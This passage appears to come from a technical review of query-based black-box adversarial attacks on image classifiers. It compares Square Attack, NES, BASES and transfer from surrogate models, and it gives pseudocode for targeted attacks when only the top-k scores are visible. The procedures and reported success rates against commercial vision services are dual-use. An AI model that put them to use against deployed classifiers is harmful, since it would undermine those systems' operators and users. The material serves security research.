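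Andriushchenko and colleagues explain the square shape by how convolutional networks process images. These networks begin by sliding small filters across the image, and a filter's output can change most when the attack has changed every pixel under it. For a given number of pixels, a square fully covers the filter in the most positions. A 6 × 6 square covers a 3 × 3 filter in 16 positions, while a 3 × 12 strip, which also has 36 pixels, covers it in 10. Scattered pixels would rarely cover a whole filter.

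Using one sign per colour suits the similarity of neighbouring slopes, which the bandit attack exploits with its tiles.

In tests on ResNet-50, changing scattered pixels, each with its own random sign, took a mean of 401 queries. Changing squares of pixels, still with independent signs, reduced the mean to 153, and using one sign per colour in each square reduced it to 73. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the mean from 73 to 91 and the median from 11 to 26.

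The theory supports the method less fully than these tests do. For a smooth loss and no budget, the search provably approaches a point where the loss is flat, but the proof covers only squares whose pixels have independent signs. A square with one sign can miss a checkerboard pattern of slopes entirely, because the positive and negative slopes cancel.

For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the margin loss with cross-entropy because the attack needed more queries with the margin loss. They suspect that, with a thousand classes, the highest-scoring class other than the target keeps changing, so changes to the image that lower one class's score cancel earlier changes that lowered another's.

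These are their ImageNet results with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The limit was 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones, which used random target labels.

| Goal and network | Square: failed | Square: mean / median queries | Bandit: failed | Bandit: mean / median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, InceptionV3 | 0.3% | 197 / 24 | 3.4% | 957 / 218 |
| Untargeted, ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 / 11 | 1.4% | 727 / 136 |
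| Untargeted, VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 / 1 | 2.0% | 394 / 36 |
| Targeted, InceptionV3 | 0.0% | 4,584 / 2,859 | 7.5% | 25,341 / 18,053 |

On InceptionV3, the bandit attack does better here than in its designers' untargeted tests. Andriushchenko and colleagues had found a bug in its code, which selected the images to attack without first standardising them as the network expected. Fixing the bug also cut the attack's ℓ2 failure rate on VGG-16 to 10.2%, below the rate Ilyas and colleagues reported for NES. But nobody reran NES with the fix, so it is unclear which attack is better on VGG-16.

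### Genetic and Bayesian search

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered images instead of one. In each round it favours those with the lowest loss, combines them and adds random changes. Evolution strategies, which are closely related, adjust the distribution from which they draw new candidates. One of them, DFO-CMA, succeeded on every image in the targeted InceptionV3 test. It used 6,662 queries on average, about 1.5 times as many as Square Attack.

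Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the losses seen so far and uses it to choose the most promising next query. This makes sense when an attacker can make very few queries. However, fitting the usual model, a Gaussian process, involves comparing every past query with every other, and the computation for an exact fit grows with the cube of the number of queries. The method also works poorly with many unknowns, so attackers have to compress the perturbation first.

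Andriushchenko and colleagues describe Bayesian attacks as competitive only when queries are few. Even with fewer than 200 queries, Square Attack's success rate was about 20% higher than that of the Bayesian attack they compared it with.

BruSLeAttack changes a small number of pixels and chooses each new change using a record of which earlier ones helped. Javeri and colleagues found that it fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on 80% of images within 1,000 queries.

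### Search and gradient estimation at equal budgets

In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) ran both families of attack against the same undefended networks. All the attacks were untargeted, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. The means include only successful attacks.

| Attack | ImageNet, ResNet-50: success | Mean queries | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: success | Mean queries |
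|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.3% | 1,406 | 99.5% | 347 |
| ZO-signSGD | 79.2% | 1,615 | 94.6% | 371 |
| Bandit | 99.6% | 428 | 100% | 213 |
| SignHunter | 100% | 314 | 100% | 213 |
| Square Attack | 100% | 74 | 100% | 115 |

Square Attack needed a third of NES's queries on the small CIFAR-10 images and about a nineteenth on ImageNet. But avoiding gradient estimation explains only part of this difference. SignHunter and the bandit attack needed about the same number of queries on CIFAR-10, and on a third network, WideResNet-28-10, the bandit attack needed 210 queries while SignHunter needed 282.

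The 2019 test of Square Attack's design supports the same conclusion. When the search used scattered pixels with independent signs, it needed about as many queries on ResNet-50 as the bandit attack does in this table. Most of Square Attack's advantage over the bandit attack therefore seems to come from the squares and their shared signs.

With a limit of 1,000 queries, Javeri and colleagues report success rates of 97.9% for Square Attack and 76.5% for the bandit attack against ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. A transformer cuts the image into fixed tiles and has no small sliding filters, so the effect of squares on such filters can't be the only reason that squares work.

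On ResNet-50, they measured a mean of 134 queries for Square Attack, while Dashtbani and colleagues measured 74. A stricter query limit should lower the mean over successes, so the two tests must differ in some other way, perhaps in the images or the attack's settings. Because of such differences, small gaps between papers' results mean little.

The ranking of attacks also depends on the norm. Suya and colleagues conclude that search tends to work better within a fixed perturbation budget, especially an ℓ∞ one, and gradient estimation when the attacker wants the smallest possible change. Because all pixel values share one ℓ2 budget, the ℓ2 version of Square Attack has to erase the change in one square to make a larger one elsewhere. In targeted ℓ2 attacks on InceptionV3, Square Attack failed on 33.5% of 200 images, compared with 24.5% for the bandit attack and 25.5% for SimBA-DCT.

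### Why easy successes say little

In the VGG-16 test, Square Attack needed a median of one query. The random stripes it starts with changed the label of at least half the images before the search began. A high untargeted success rate on such a network partly measures the network's sensitivity to noise, and is little evidence of how well the attack searches. Suya and colleagues similarly object to easy tests because, when nearly every attack succeeds, the results don't predict which will do better in harder settings.

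The usual budget of 0.05 is also large. Andriushchenko and colleagues say that all the attacks they compared visibly change the image at that budget. When they cut it to 4/255, less than a third as much, Square Attack's mean query count on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 652, and its failure rate on InceptionV3 rose from 0.3% to 5.4%.

Choosing a target label makes a larger difference. On InceptionV3 at the full budget, the mean number of queries rose from 197 for untargeted attacks to 4,584 for targeted ones. Random stripes often produce some wrong label but rarely one particular label out of 999.

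### Changing 1–2% of the image

Some attacks limit how many pixels change but let those pixels take any colour. One of them, STROKE (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026), draws thin rectangles that look like scratches. In untargeted attacks, each rectangle is 24 pixels long and one or two pixels wide. About 21 of the one-pixel-wide rectangles would cover 1% of a 224-by-224-pixel image.

The attack first adds strokes, trying 25 random candidates at a time and keeping the best. Once the strokes cover the planned area, it removes one at a time and tries 25 replacements, keeping any that improves the loss.

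With up to 10,000 queries and a nominal 2% of the image, STROKE had these success rates on undefended ImageNet networks:

| Network | Untargeted | Mean queries | Targeted | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.4% | 796 | 43.0% | 7,544 |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 176 | 80.0% | 4,417 |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.2% | 1,131 | 70.8% | 5,684 |

These means count each failure as 10,000 queries. At a nominal coverage threshold of 1%, untargeted success was still between 92.8% and 100%, but targeted success on ResNet-50 fell to 31.8%. The threshold is nominal because the attack stops adding strokes when the average coverage over a batch of images reaches it, so a single image can exceed it.

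IMPACT, an earlier attack that evolves irregular patches, did better than STROKE in targeted attacks on ResNet-50, with 57.8% at the 2% setting. But it was far slower, taking 22.5 seconds per image in an untargeted comparison on the same hardware, while STROKE took 0.22.

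## How far do publicly available models cut the number of queries?

The attacks described so far learn about the victim model only by querying it. But anyone can download trained classifiers. In 2022 Torchvision, a widely used software library, offered 56 for ImageNet alone. An attacker can read a downloaded model's weights and run projected gradient descent on it for as long as the hardware allows. An adversarial example made against such a surrogate often fools other classifiers too, which is called transfer. Trying it on the victim model takes one query.

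### How often examples transfer

Transfer works much better for untargeted attacks than for targeted ones. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) explain in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* that an untargeted example only has to disrupt the features a network extracts, in any direction. They cite MIM, an attack that adds momentum to the gradient steps. It fooled some victim models on up to 87.9% of images in untargeted attacks, but on about 20% at best in targeted ones.

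An early test on Clarifai, a commercial service, gave a similar figure. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2017) made targeted examples against several surrogates at once, and Clarifai returned a label close to the target for 18% of them.

Targeted transfer has since improved a great deal, at least between ImageNet networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made targeted examples against a single ResNet-50, with 300 gradient steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, or about 0.063. The best method on average was L2T, which transforms the image before computing each gradient so that the example doesn't fit one network too closely. It produced the target label on 80.5% of images for VGG-16 and 41.5% for a vision transformer, ViT. On a network trained on adversarial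 examples to resist them, its success rate was 0.2%. The rise from 18% to 80.5% overstates the progress, because these networks all use ImageNet's labels, while Clarifai has its own.

Local computing time also matters. In their survey, Suya and colleagues attacked DenseNet-201 with targeted examples made against four surrogates. One method's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough. The examples fooled the surrogates almost immediately, so an attacker who stopped at that point would have missed most of the increase. Running longer doesn't always help, since untargeted success against an adversarially trained network peaked after about ten iterations.

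Using several surrogates also helps. In untargeted attacks using ten steps of the same momentum method, Wang and colleagues fooled ViT on 14.5% of images with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate and on 32.2% after adding three more convolutional networks.

### Starting from a transferred example

If the example doesn't transfer, the attacker can still use it as the starting point for a query attack. Suya, Chi and colleagues tested this idea in *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019). They made an example against a group of surrogate models and tried it on the victim model. If it failed, they started an ordinary gradient-estimation attack from that example, still measuring the perturbation budget from the original photograph.

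On CIFAR-10, where 63.6% of the targeted candidates transferred directly, starting NES from the candidates cut the average number of queries per adversarial example from 1,091 to 340. On ImageNet, only 3.4% transferred, and the average fell from 18,797 to 14,430. Most of the ImageNet saving came from candidates that had failed to transfer. For those, NES needed 14,939 queries when it started from the candidates and 19,030 when it started from the original photographs. The target was always the label to which the classifier gave the lowest probability, which makes this a hard test. The ImageNet figures come from only 100 images.

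The 2019 study also considered an attacker who needs some adversarial examples but doesn't care which photographs they come from. Such an attacker can try the most promising photographs first. Getting ten successes from 100 ImageNet photographs this way took over 70% fewer queries than attacking them in random order.

### Surrogate gradients as search directions

A surrogate's gradient can also guide the search itself. P-RGF, an attack from 2019, tilts the random probes of a gradient estimator towards it. If $v$ is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1 and $\xi_i$ is a random direction, P-RGF probes along

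$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,\frac{(I - vv^\top)\xi_i}{\|(I - vv^\top)\xi_i\|}$$

The matrix $I - vv^\top$ removes the component of $\xi_i$ along $v$. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the probes favor the surrogate's gradient. With λ at 0.25, every probe has a cosine of 0.5 with that gradient, and with λ at 1, every probe points along it.

The difficulty is that the gradients of two networks are nearly perpendicular. Liu and colleagues had seen this on ImageNet, and Suya and colleagues gave up on the idea after finding the same on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in 2019. But a nearly perpendicular gradient can still be useful in a space with this many dimensions. By the cosine formula for NES, a surrogate gradient with a cosine of only 0.05 would be as good as an estimate from about 670 pairs of queries. However, a surrogate's errors may repeat from step to step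 instead of cancelling out as those of NES do.

ODS, from 2020, gets varied directions from a surrogate by giving each of its thousand logits a random weight and taking the gradient of the weighted sum. Each direction therefore changes the surrogate's output strongly, but differently each time. ODS-RGF uses these directions as probes in a gradient estimator. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* introduced GFCS, which first tries the gradient of the attack's own loss on a surrogate and switches to ODS directions when that stops helping.

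Cai and colleagues compared these methods in targeted attacks on VGG-19, with at most 500 queries per image. GFCS succeeded on 89.1% of images, ODS on 49.0%, and P-RGF on almost none, although P-RGF succeeded on 93.5% in untargeted attacks.

### A baseline with the same surrogates

When ODS-RGF appeared, its designers compared it with Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues repeated the test in their survey and added a simple alternative, Hybrid-Square. It makes adversarial examples against the same four surrogates, tries them on the victim model and runs Square Attack on the images where they fail.

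| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | no | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | yes | 100% | 117 |

In the original comparison, ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries as Square Attack, but it also had four extra networks to learn from, so the result did not show that it searches better. When both attacks had those networks, ODS-RGF needed more than ten times as many queries as Square Attack. The idea behind Hybrid-Square was published in 2019, before ODS-RGF.

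Most of the reduction in queries with Hybrid-Square probably came from transfer. A mean of 117 queries would result if about 95% of the images transferred on the first try and each of the rest needed the usual 2,317. A new attack that uses surrogates therefore has to outperform transfer followed by an ordinary search, with the same surrogates, to show that its search method helps.

### Searching over a few numbers instead of an image

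TREMBA, from 2019, uses surrogates to train a generator, a network that turns a short code into a perturbation. The attacker then uses queries to search over the code's 1,568 numbers instead of over the pixels. Each generator works for only one target label, so an attacker who wanted to choose any ImageNet label would have to train a thousand generators.

BASES, the attack by Cai and colleagues, needs no generator and searches over only 20 numbers. They are weights $w_1, \dots, w_{20}$ that add up to 1, one for each of 20 surrogates, and they determine how much each surrogate counts when the attacker computes the perturbation:

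$$x^*(w) = \arg\min_{x'} \sum_{i=1}^{20} w_i\,L(f_i(x'), t)$$

Here $f_i$ is the $i$-th surrogate, $t$ is the target label and $L$ is the targeted margin. The perturbation must stay within the budget. The attack works as follows:

1. Give every surrogate the same weight, 0.05.
2. Run ten steps of projected gradient descent on the weighted loss, using the surrogates' exact gradients.
3. Send the resulting image to the victim model, and stop if it returns the target label.
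4. Pick one surrogate. Make two new sets of weights, one with its weight raised by 0.005 and one with it lowered by 0.005, and rescale each set to add up to 1.
5. Compute a new image for each set and query the victim model with both. Stop if either succeeds, and otherwise keep the weights and perturbation that gave the lower loss.
6. Move on to the next surrogate and return to step 4, up to a limit of 50 queries.

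Raising one surrogate's weight and rescaling gives it 0.0547 and the others 0.0498 each. The change is small, but the attacker only needs to know whether the victim model's loss fell when one surrogate counted for slightly more. Cai and colleagues got about the same results when they replaced these paired queries with exact gradients from the victim model.

These are their targeted results on 1,000 images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. BASES stopped at 50 queries, and the others at 500.

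| Attack | Numbers searched | VGG-19: success | Mean queries | ResNeXt-50: success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODS | 1,000 | 49.0% | 261 | 42.7% | 270 |
| GFCS | 1,000 | 89.1% | 101 | 92.9% | 86 |
| TREMBA | 1,568 | 89.2% | 92 | 85.1% | 100 |
| Transfer, then Square Attack | whole image | 64.7% | 34 | 84.3% | 25 |
| BASES | 20 | 95.9% | 3.0 | 99.7% | 1.8 |

The mean query counts seem to cover only successful attacks. Counting each failed attack on VGG-19 at its full query limit would raise the mean to about 5 for BASES and about 136 for TREMBA, so BASES would still need far fewer queries. BASES also did well with harder target labels, with a 97% success rate on DenseNet-121 even when the target was the least likely label.

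The comparison with TREMBA is unequal, however, because BASES had 20 surrogates and TREMBA's generator had learned from only four. When BASES also had four, it was ahead of TREMBA with few queries but behind with more. GFCS had the same 20 surrogates as BASES but used only one per query.

The fairest comparison with BASES in the table is transfer followed by Square Attack, which started from the same equal-weight image. On DenseNet-121, that image alone succeeded for 75.5% of photographs. Square Attack succeeded on 34% of the rest within 500 queries, while BASES succeeded on nearly all of them within 50. Searching over the weights therefore improves on transfer alone. But 500 queries is a tight limit for Square Attack, which needed 4,584 on average in targeted attacks on InceptionV3.

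On VGG-19, success rose from 54% at the first query to 96% after 50, but some of this gain may also come from extra computation. BASES carries its best perturbation forward and gives it more gradient steps in each round, and Suya and colleagues found in their survey that longer runs alone can greatly improve targeted transfer. A fair test of the weights would give the equal-weight image the same number of steps.

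BASES moves much of the work from the victim's service to the attacker's own hardware. With 20 surrogates, computing the image for one query took about 18 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. Three queries would therefore take nearly a minute, a delay most attackers would accept.

Untargeted attacks need little searching. The equal-weight image fooled each of the three victim models on more than 94% of photographs at the first query, and BASES needed 1.2 queries on average. BASES also changed Google Cloud Vision's top label on 91 of 100 images, using an average of 2.9 queries per image.

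### Diffusion models and distilled attention

Newer attacks use diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise from it in many small steps. *Latent Danger Zone* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains one on adversarial examples made against two surrogates, VGG-16 and a vision transformer. The attack, JAD, also merges the surrogates' attention maps, which mark the regions of a picture that matter most to a network's output, and trains the diffusion model to concentrate on the same regions, a technique called attention distillation. The aim is to find weaknesses that convolutional networks and transformers share.

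In targeted ImageNet attacks, with a budget of 16/255 and at most 1,000 queries, JAD had these results:

| Victim model | Type | Success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 93.7% | 2.4 |
| DenseNet-169 | convolutional | 93.7% | 2.1 |
| Swin-T | transformer | 57.1% | 27.2 |
| ViT-S | transformer | 48.7% | 15.2 |
| DeiT-Base | transformer | 47.1% | 11.5 |

The transformers remained much harder to attack, even though one of the surrogates was a transformer. The success rates against them match 4/7, 19/39 and 8/17 to two decimal places, which suggests that each was measured on a few dozen images.

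RayS had the best targeted result of any rival on ResNet-50, at 9.5%, but the baselines were again unequal. RayS uses only labels and no surrogates, and MCG-Attack had VGG-16 but no transformer. Li and colleagues did not include BASES, TREMBA or GFCS. They also describe the final stage in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In the text, the victim model scores several candidates at every diffusion step, which would take far more than two or three queries. In the pseudocode, the surrogates guide the search and the victim model receives one image per round.

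The 2026 diffusion attack by Chen and colleagues uses a public image generator, Stable Diffusion, but no surrogate classifier. It steers the last five denoising steps with the victim model's scores. It reduced the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 21.3% with 360 queries per image and to 12.1% with 720. The best transfer attack in their comparison used a surrogate and sent no queries while making its examples, and it reduced average accuracy to 17.7%. As a rough estimate, the surrogate therefore replaced between 360 and 720 queries per image. These attacks were untargeted, and the transfer attack distorted the pictures more.

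Chen and colleagues also tried steering the generator towards whichever wrong class the victim model currently gave the highest probability. This required one extra query per step and reduced accuracy further, to 6.1%, but the pictures began to show features of the wrong class.

### When surrogate and victim have less in common

In all these ImageNet experiments, the attacker's surrogates were trained on the same photographs and labels as the victim model. They often included close variants of the victim's architecture, too. The 20 surrogates in BASES included VGG-13 and VGG-16 for the attack on VGG-19, and two larger DenseNets for the attack on DenseNet-121.

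A difference in architecture reduces transfer but doesn't prevent it. In another test, Cai and colleagues saved the perturbations that BASES made while attacking VGG-19 and tried them in order on six other networks. Five gave the target label on almost every image. The sixth, ViT-L-16, is a transformer, and only one of the 20 surrogates was a transformer. It gave the target label on 18% of images after the first perturbation and 63% after the last.

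Differences in how the surrogate and victim models were trained can reduce the saving more. In 2019 Suya and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples. In untargeted attacks, 10.1% of candidates from ordinary surrogates transferred, and starting NES from those candidates saved less than 1% of its queries. With surrogates trained in the same way as the victim, 40.7% transferred and the saving was 32%. Against an ordinary network, however, switching to those surrogates cut targeted transfer from 63.6% to 18.4%. Suya's team tried all 31 combinations of five surrogates and found none that worked well against both kinds of victim, so an attacker needs to guess how the victim was trained.

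There is much less evidence for victims whose data or labels differ from the surrogate's. A targeted attack depends most directly on the labels, because computing its loss on a surrogate requires a score for the target label. If the surrogate lacks that class, the attacker must substitute the nearest one and hope that the victim model treats the two alike. In their survey, Suya and colleagues report that removing the overlap in data can seriously reduce success and that partial overlap gives better results than none, but they give no figures for the size of the effect. They found no attack designed for attackers who have plenty of data that only partly resembles the victim's, although they consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice.

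An attacker without a suitable surrogate could train one to imitate the victim model's answers, but Suya and colleagues cite a method that used at least four million queries to do this for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker has to train the surrogate only once. However, NES needed 1,091 queries per adversarial example on CIFAR-10 in the 2019 tests, so even if the surrogate made every later attack possible without queries, it would reduce the total only after about 3,700 examples.

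## Why does showing only the top k scores defeat the usual targeted attack, and what gets round it?

Most of the query attacks described so far compute their loss from scores the victim model returns. If a service returns only the k highest scores, such an attack can't continue unless the scores it needs are among them.

### Untargeted attacks lose little

An untargeted attack succeeds once the correct label is no longer ranked first. Until then, that label's score is visible to the attacker, even at k = 1. Suya and colleagues conclude that untargeted full-score attacks can be used directly in the top-k setting, since most of them need only that score.

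To compute the margin, the attacker also needs the strongest rival label's score. That label is in second place until the attack succeeds, so k = 2 is enough. At k = 1 the attacker sees only the correct label's probability, which is a poorer guide than the margin, but the attacker can still try to lower it.

Two scores are also enough for the version of the diffusion attack by Chen and colleagues that raises whichever wrong label currently scores highest.

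*Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) describes an untargeted attack on Google Cloud Vision that used only the list of labels and scores the service returned. The loss was the highest score among the original top three labels, and the attack lowered it until all three had dropped off the list. For one photograph of a panda, the top three labels all related to pandas and scored above 95%. After the attack, the list contained only labels for local details of the picture.

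### Why a targeted attack stalls

A classifier with 1,000 labels might return only the five highest scores. For a photograph of a cat, these might be "tabby" 0.71, "tiger cat" 0.18, "Egyptian cat" 0.06, "lynx" 0.01 and "Persian cat" 0.005. The other 995 labels share the remaining 0.035. The attacker wants the classifier to label the image "toaster", but that label has a probability of 0.000002, so it isn't among the five returned.

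The NES estimator sends queries in pairs, adding a small random change to the input in one and subtracting the same change in the other. Suppose one pair returns probabilities of 0.00000203 and 0.00000197 for "toaster". An attacker with full scores would see the log-probability differ by 0.03. With σ at 0.001, that is a slope of 15 along the random direction, which is usable even though the probabilities are tiny.

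With five scores, "toaster" is missing from both responses. The attacker can only enter the same placeholder for each, such as 0, and the difference is 0. The same happens with every other pair, so the whole estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[0 - 0\right]\delta_i = 0$$

The sign of zero is zero, so the image doesn't move, and the next round starts from the same image and gives the same result, however many queries it uses. To enter the list, "toaster" would have to become 2,500 times more likely, enough to overtake "Persian cat". Its log-probability would have to rise by 7.8, about 500 times the increase from the better of the two probes.

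Random search fails in the same way. It keeps a proposed change only if the loss falls, and a placeholder loss never falls, so it rejects every change.

The attacker can infer from the visible scores that "toaster" scores at most 0.005 and that the 995 hidden scores add up to 0.035. But a rise in that total could come from any of the hidden labels, so pushing it up amounts to an untargeted attack.

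A randomly chosen target label is unlikely to be among the top k scores. Suppose a model has a thousand labels, the correct one ranks first, and the attacker picks a target at random from the other 999. The chance that the target appears in the top five is 4 in 999, or 0.4%, and the chance that it appears in the top ten is 0.9%. Even with the 200 scores that Clarifai returns on request, the chance would be only about 20%.

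Recent work often does not address this problem. STROKE, a 2026 attack that draws thin strokes, raises the target's probability directly, and Gupta and colleagues chose its targets at random from all the remaining classes. Its targeted success rates therefore depend on access to a score that a top-5 service would almost never show at the start. In their 2026 paper, Fu and colleagues likewise define a score-based attacker as someone who can read a score for each class.

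Some services limit the list by score as well as by rank. According to *LFAA* (2023), Google Cloud Vision returned only labels with a score of at least 50%. A target label at 49% would then be hidden, just like one at zero, even if only three labels were showing.

### Starting from an image that already has the target label

Ilyas and colleagues got round the problem by starting with a different image, one that the victim model already gives the target label, and moving it towards the original while keeping that label among the top k scores. The usual attack starts with the original image and searches within the perturbation budget for a version that gets the target label. *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), a blog post from their research group, LabSix, describes the method as gradually turning one image into the other.

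To get a classifier to label a photograph of a cat "toaster", the attacker starts with a photograph of a toaster and first brings it within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5 of the cat photograph. If a pixel value is 0.2 in the cat picture and 0.9 in the toaster picture, the attacker lowers it to 0.7. Values already within the limit stay the same, so the picture still looks largely like a toaster. The attacker then shrinks the limit. At 0.3, that pixel value can be at most 0.5, and at the final limit of 0.05 it can be at most 0.25.

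Cutting the limit straight to 0.05 would leave a cat with a faint imprint of a toaster, which the classifier would very likely label a cat. The attacker therefore tightens the limit a little at a time and, between reductions, takes NES steps to raise the target's score. These steps are possible because "toaster" is now in the list, so its score can be compared from one probe to the next. Each gain in score leaves room to tighten the limit again.

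In symbols, with $x$ as the original image, $t$ as the target label and $x^{(s)}$ as the image after step $s$, the two alternating parts are

$$\epsilon_s = \min \epsilon' \ \text{ such that } \ \mathrm{rank}\left(t \mid \Pi_{\epsilon'}(x^{(s-1)})\right) \leq k$$

$$x^{(s)} = \arg\max_{x'} \; P\left(t \mid \Pi_{\epsilon_{s-1}}(x')\right)$$

The first step finds the tightest limit that keeps the target in the top k, and the second raises the target's probability within the current limit. In practice, the attacker does a little of each in every round instead of solving either exactly.

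Both versions of the paper print the first condition as "rank less than k". That must be a slip. The top label has rank 1, so at k = 1 no image could meet the condition, and yet Ilyas and colleagues ran the attack at k = 1. Their pseudocode has two more slips. It subtracts the gradient of the target's probability, which would lower it, and it never shrinks the step size in the inner loop, so it could retry the same failed step forever. With these points corrected, the attack looks like this:

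```
Given: original image x, target label t, list length k,
       start image s that the victim model labels t

limit ← 0.5
cut   ← 0.001
a     ← s, with each value moved to within limit of x

repeat until limit = 0.05 and t is the top label for a:
    g         ← NES estimate of the gradient of t's score at a
    new_limit ← max(limit − cut, 0.05)
    step      ← largest step size

    while step ≥ smallest step size:
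        b ← a + step × sign(g), with each value moved
            to within new_limit of x
        query b
        if t is in the top k for b:
            a     ← b
            limit ← new_limit
            leave the inner loop
        step ← step / 2

    if no step kept t in the top k:
        cut ← cut / 2        (a and limit stay as they were)
```

At k = 1, the target must stay in first place throughout, so the attack is finished as soon as the limit reaches 0.05. At k = 5, the target can drop as low as fifth along the way, which makes the limit easier to reduce, but the attacker may then need extra rounds at the final limit to bring the target back to first.

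### Probes that lose the target

Even when the target is in the top k for the current image, a random probe around that image may push it out. The published pseudocode doesn't cover this case. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.natural_evolutionary_strategy* (2019), Huawei's separate implementation of the attack, gives the target a probability of 0 for a probe that loses it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so it becomes infinite. One such probe then outweighs all the others in the average and alone sets the direction of the step. If two of them change a pixel in opposite directions, the calculation adds plus infinity to minus infinity and the result is undefined. Leaving out each such probe together with its mirror image would avoid these problems but make the estimate slightly noisier.

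Lost probes should be rare as long as the target has a comfortable lead, and the code helps maintain one. By default, it tightens the limit only when the average loss is below 0.25, which corresponds to a target probability of about 0.78. It also tests each step before accepting it. If the step would push the target out of the top k, the code keeps halving the step size until it reaches a minimum, then halves the planned reduction in the limit and tries again. It gives up once the planned reduction is below 0.002.

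### What the detour costs

In the 2018 experiments, the limit started at 0.5 and came down to 0.05 in steps of 0.001, which takes at least 450 reductions. Each reduction needs a new gradient estimate, which takes 50 queries, and at least one more query to test the new image, so the attack needs at least 22,950 queries. An attacker who sees all the scores doesn't have to lower the limit this way, and half of the full-score attacks on the same network finished within 11,550 queries.

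Ilyas and colleagues attacked InceptionV3 at k = 1, using 1,000 images and random target labels. They succeeded on 93.6% of the images, with a median of 49,624 queries. That is more than four times the full-score median and would cost about $119 per image at Clarifai's 2018 price. At 51 queries per round, the median attack took about 970 rounds, twice the minimum, so it often had to make smaller reductions or none at all.

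However, the number of queries per estimate is uncertain. The 2018 paper lists a population of 50, but its pseudocode uses two queries for each of the n random directions. Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019), in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, report that the released code uses 100 by default. If the experiments did too, the minimum would double to about 45,000 queries, and the median attack would have wasted very few rounds.

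The minimum also depends on the fixed step of 0.001. The Huawei code first tries to cut the limit by 0.5 and makes a smaller cut only if the target drops out of the top k, so an easy pair of images might need far fewer than 450 rounds.

The 2017 version of the paper reports an experiment with ten visible scores instead of one. Ilyas and colleagues otherwise used the same set-up as in their full-score test, and the attack succeeded on 95.5% of the images with a mean of 104,342 queries.

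The two query counts don't show that seeing ten scores made the attack take more queries, because one count is a median and the other is a mean that may include failed runs. If each of the 45 failed runs counted as the full million queries allowed, they alone would add 45,000 to the mean, and the successful runs would have averaged about 62,000. The success rates differ by 1.9 percentage points, which is barely more than chance could produce with 1,000 images each. These two experiments therefore give no reliable estimate of how much an attacker gains from seeing ten scores instead of one.

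Juuti and colleagues reran the attack at k = 1 on four ImageNet networks, with 100 images and up to 100,000 queries each. It succeeded on 88% to 94% of the images, and successful runs took between 28,875 and 44,158 queries on average. Chen, Carlini and Wagner also ran the attack, allowing up to five million queries per run, in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which studies a defence that looks for suspiciously similar queries. They tried to disguise the attack by altering each query before sending it. The attack failed completely when the alteration was uniform or Gaussian noise, probably because the noise drowned out the tiny differences between probes.

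### What the attacker must already have

An attacker with full scores needs only a target label. The attack from a target image also needs a picture for which the victim model already ranks that label in its top k, which means first if k = 1. Such a picture is easy to find for ImageNet. In 2017, Ilyas and colleagues took a picture of the target class from the test set. The code release for the 2018 paper, LabSix's *limited blackbox attacks*, has a separate script that prepares the starting images.

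Against a commercial service, the attacker can look online for a photograph of the target and check its label with one query. If the service gives it a different label, trying another photograph takes one more query. These queries are few compared with the tens of thousands that follow. Finding a starting photograph is an obstacle only when pictures of the target are hard to get, for example when the label is the identity of a person who has no public photographs.

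Du, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks*, describe an attack that needs no target image but doesn't let the attacker choose the target freely. It starts from a plain grey image and lowers the score of its first label, which may be "non-object" or similar, until that label drops out of the top k. It then picks a new target from the labels now visible and raises its score, taking smaller steps whenever the target is about to drop off the list. The target always has a score because the attacker chose it from the list. But Juuti and colleagues point out that people can't recognise anything in the finished images. The images show that a classifier can be confident about a meaningless picture, which is a different problem from making it misread a particular photograph.

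An attacker could also get the target label into the top k with an example transferred from another model. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) reports a test on Google Cloud Vision using examples made on a surrogate ResNet-50, with each pixel value changed by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. An example counted as a success if a label close to the target appeared anywhere in the ten returned labels. Success rates ran from 23% for "parachute" to 61% for "bulldog", although "dog" was close enough to count for "bulldog". Where this works, an attacker could then raise the target's score by ordinary queries, without a target image or the long approach from 0.5.

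### Adding surrogates

A surrogate model returns a score for every label, including the target, however little the victim model shows. Juuti and colleagues used this in PRISM, which combines the start from a target image with gradients from about ten public ImageNet networks. In the experiments, it works as follows:

1. Start with an image of the target class and a limit of 0.5 from the original.
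2. Compute the target's gradient on the surrogates, take a step along it and tighten the limit by 0.005.
3. Repeat step 2 until the limit reaches 0.05, assuming all the while that the victim model would still return the target label.
4. Query the victim model for the first time, and stop if it returns the target label.
5. Otherwise, continue with surrogate gradients at the final limit and query each new image.

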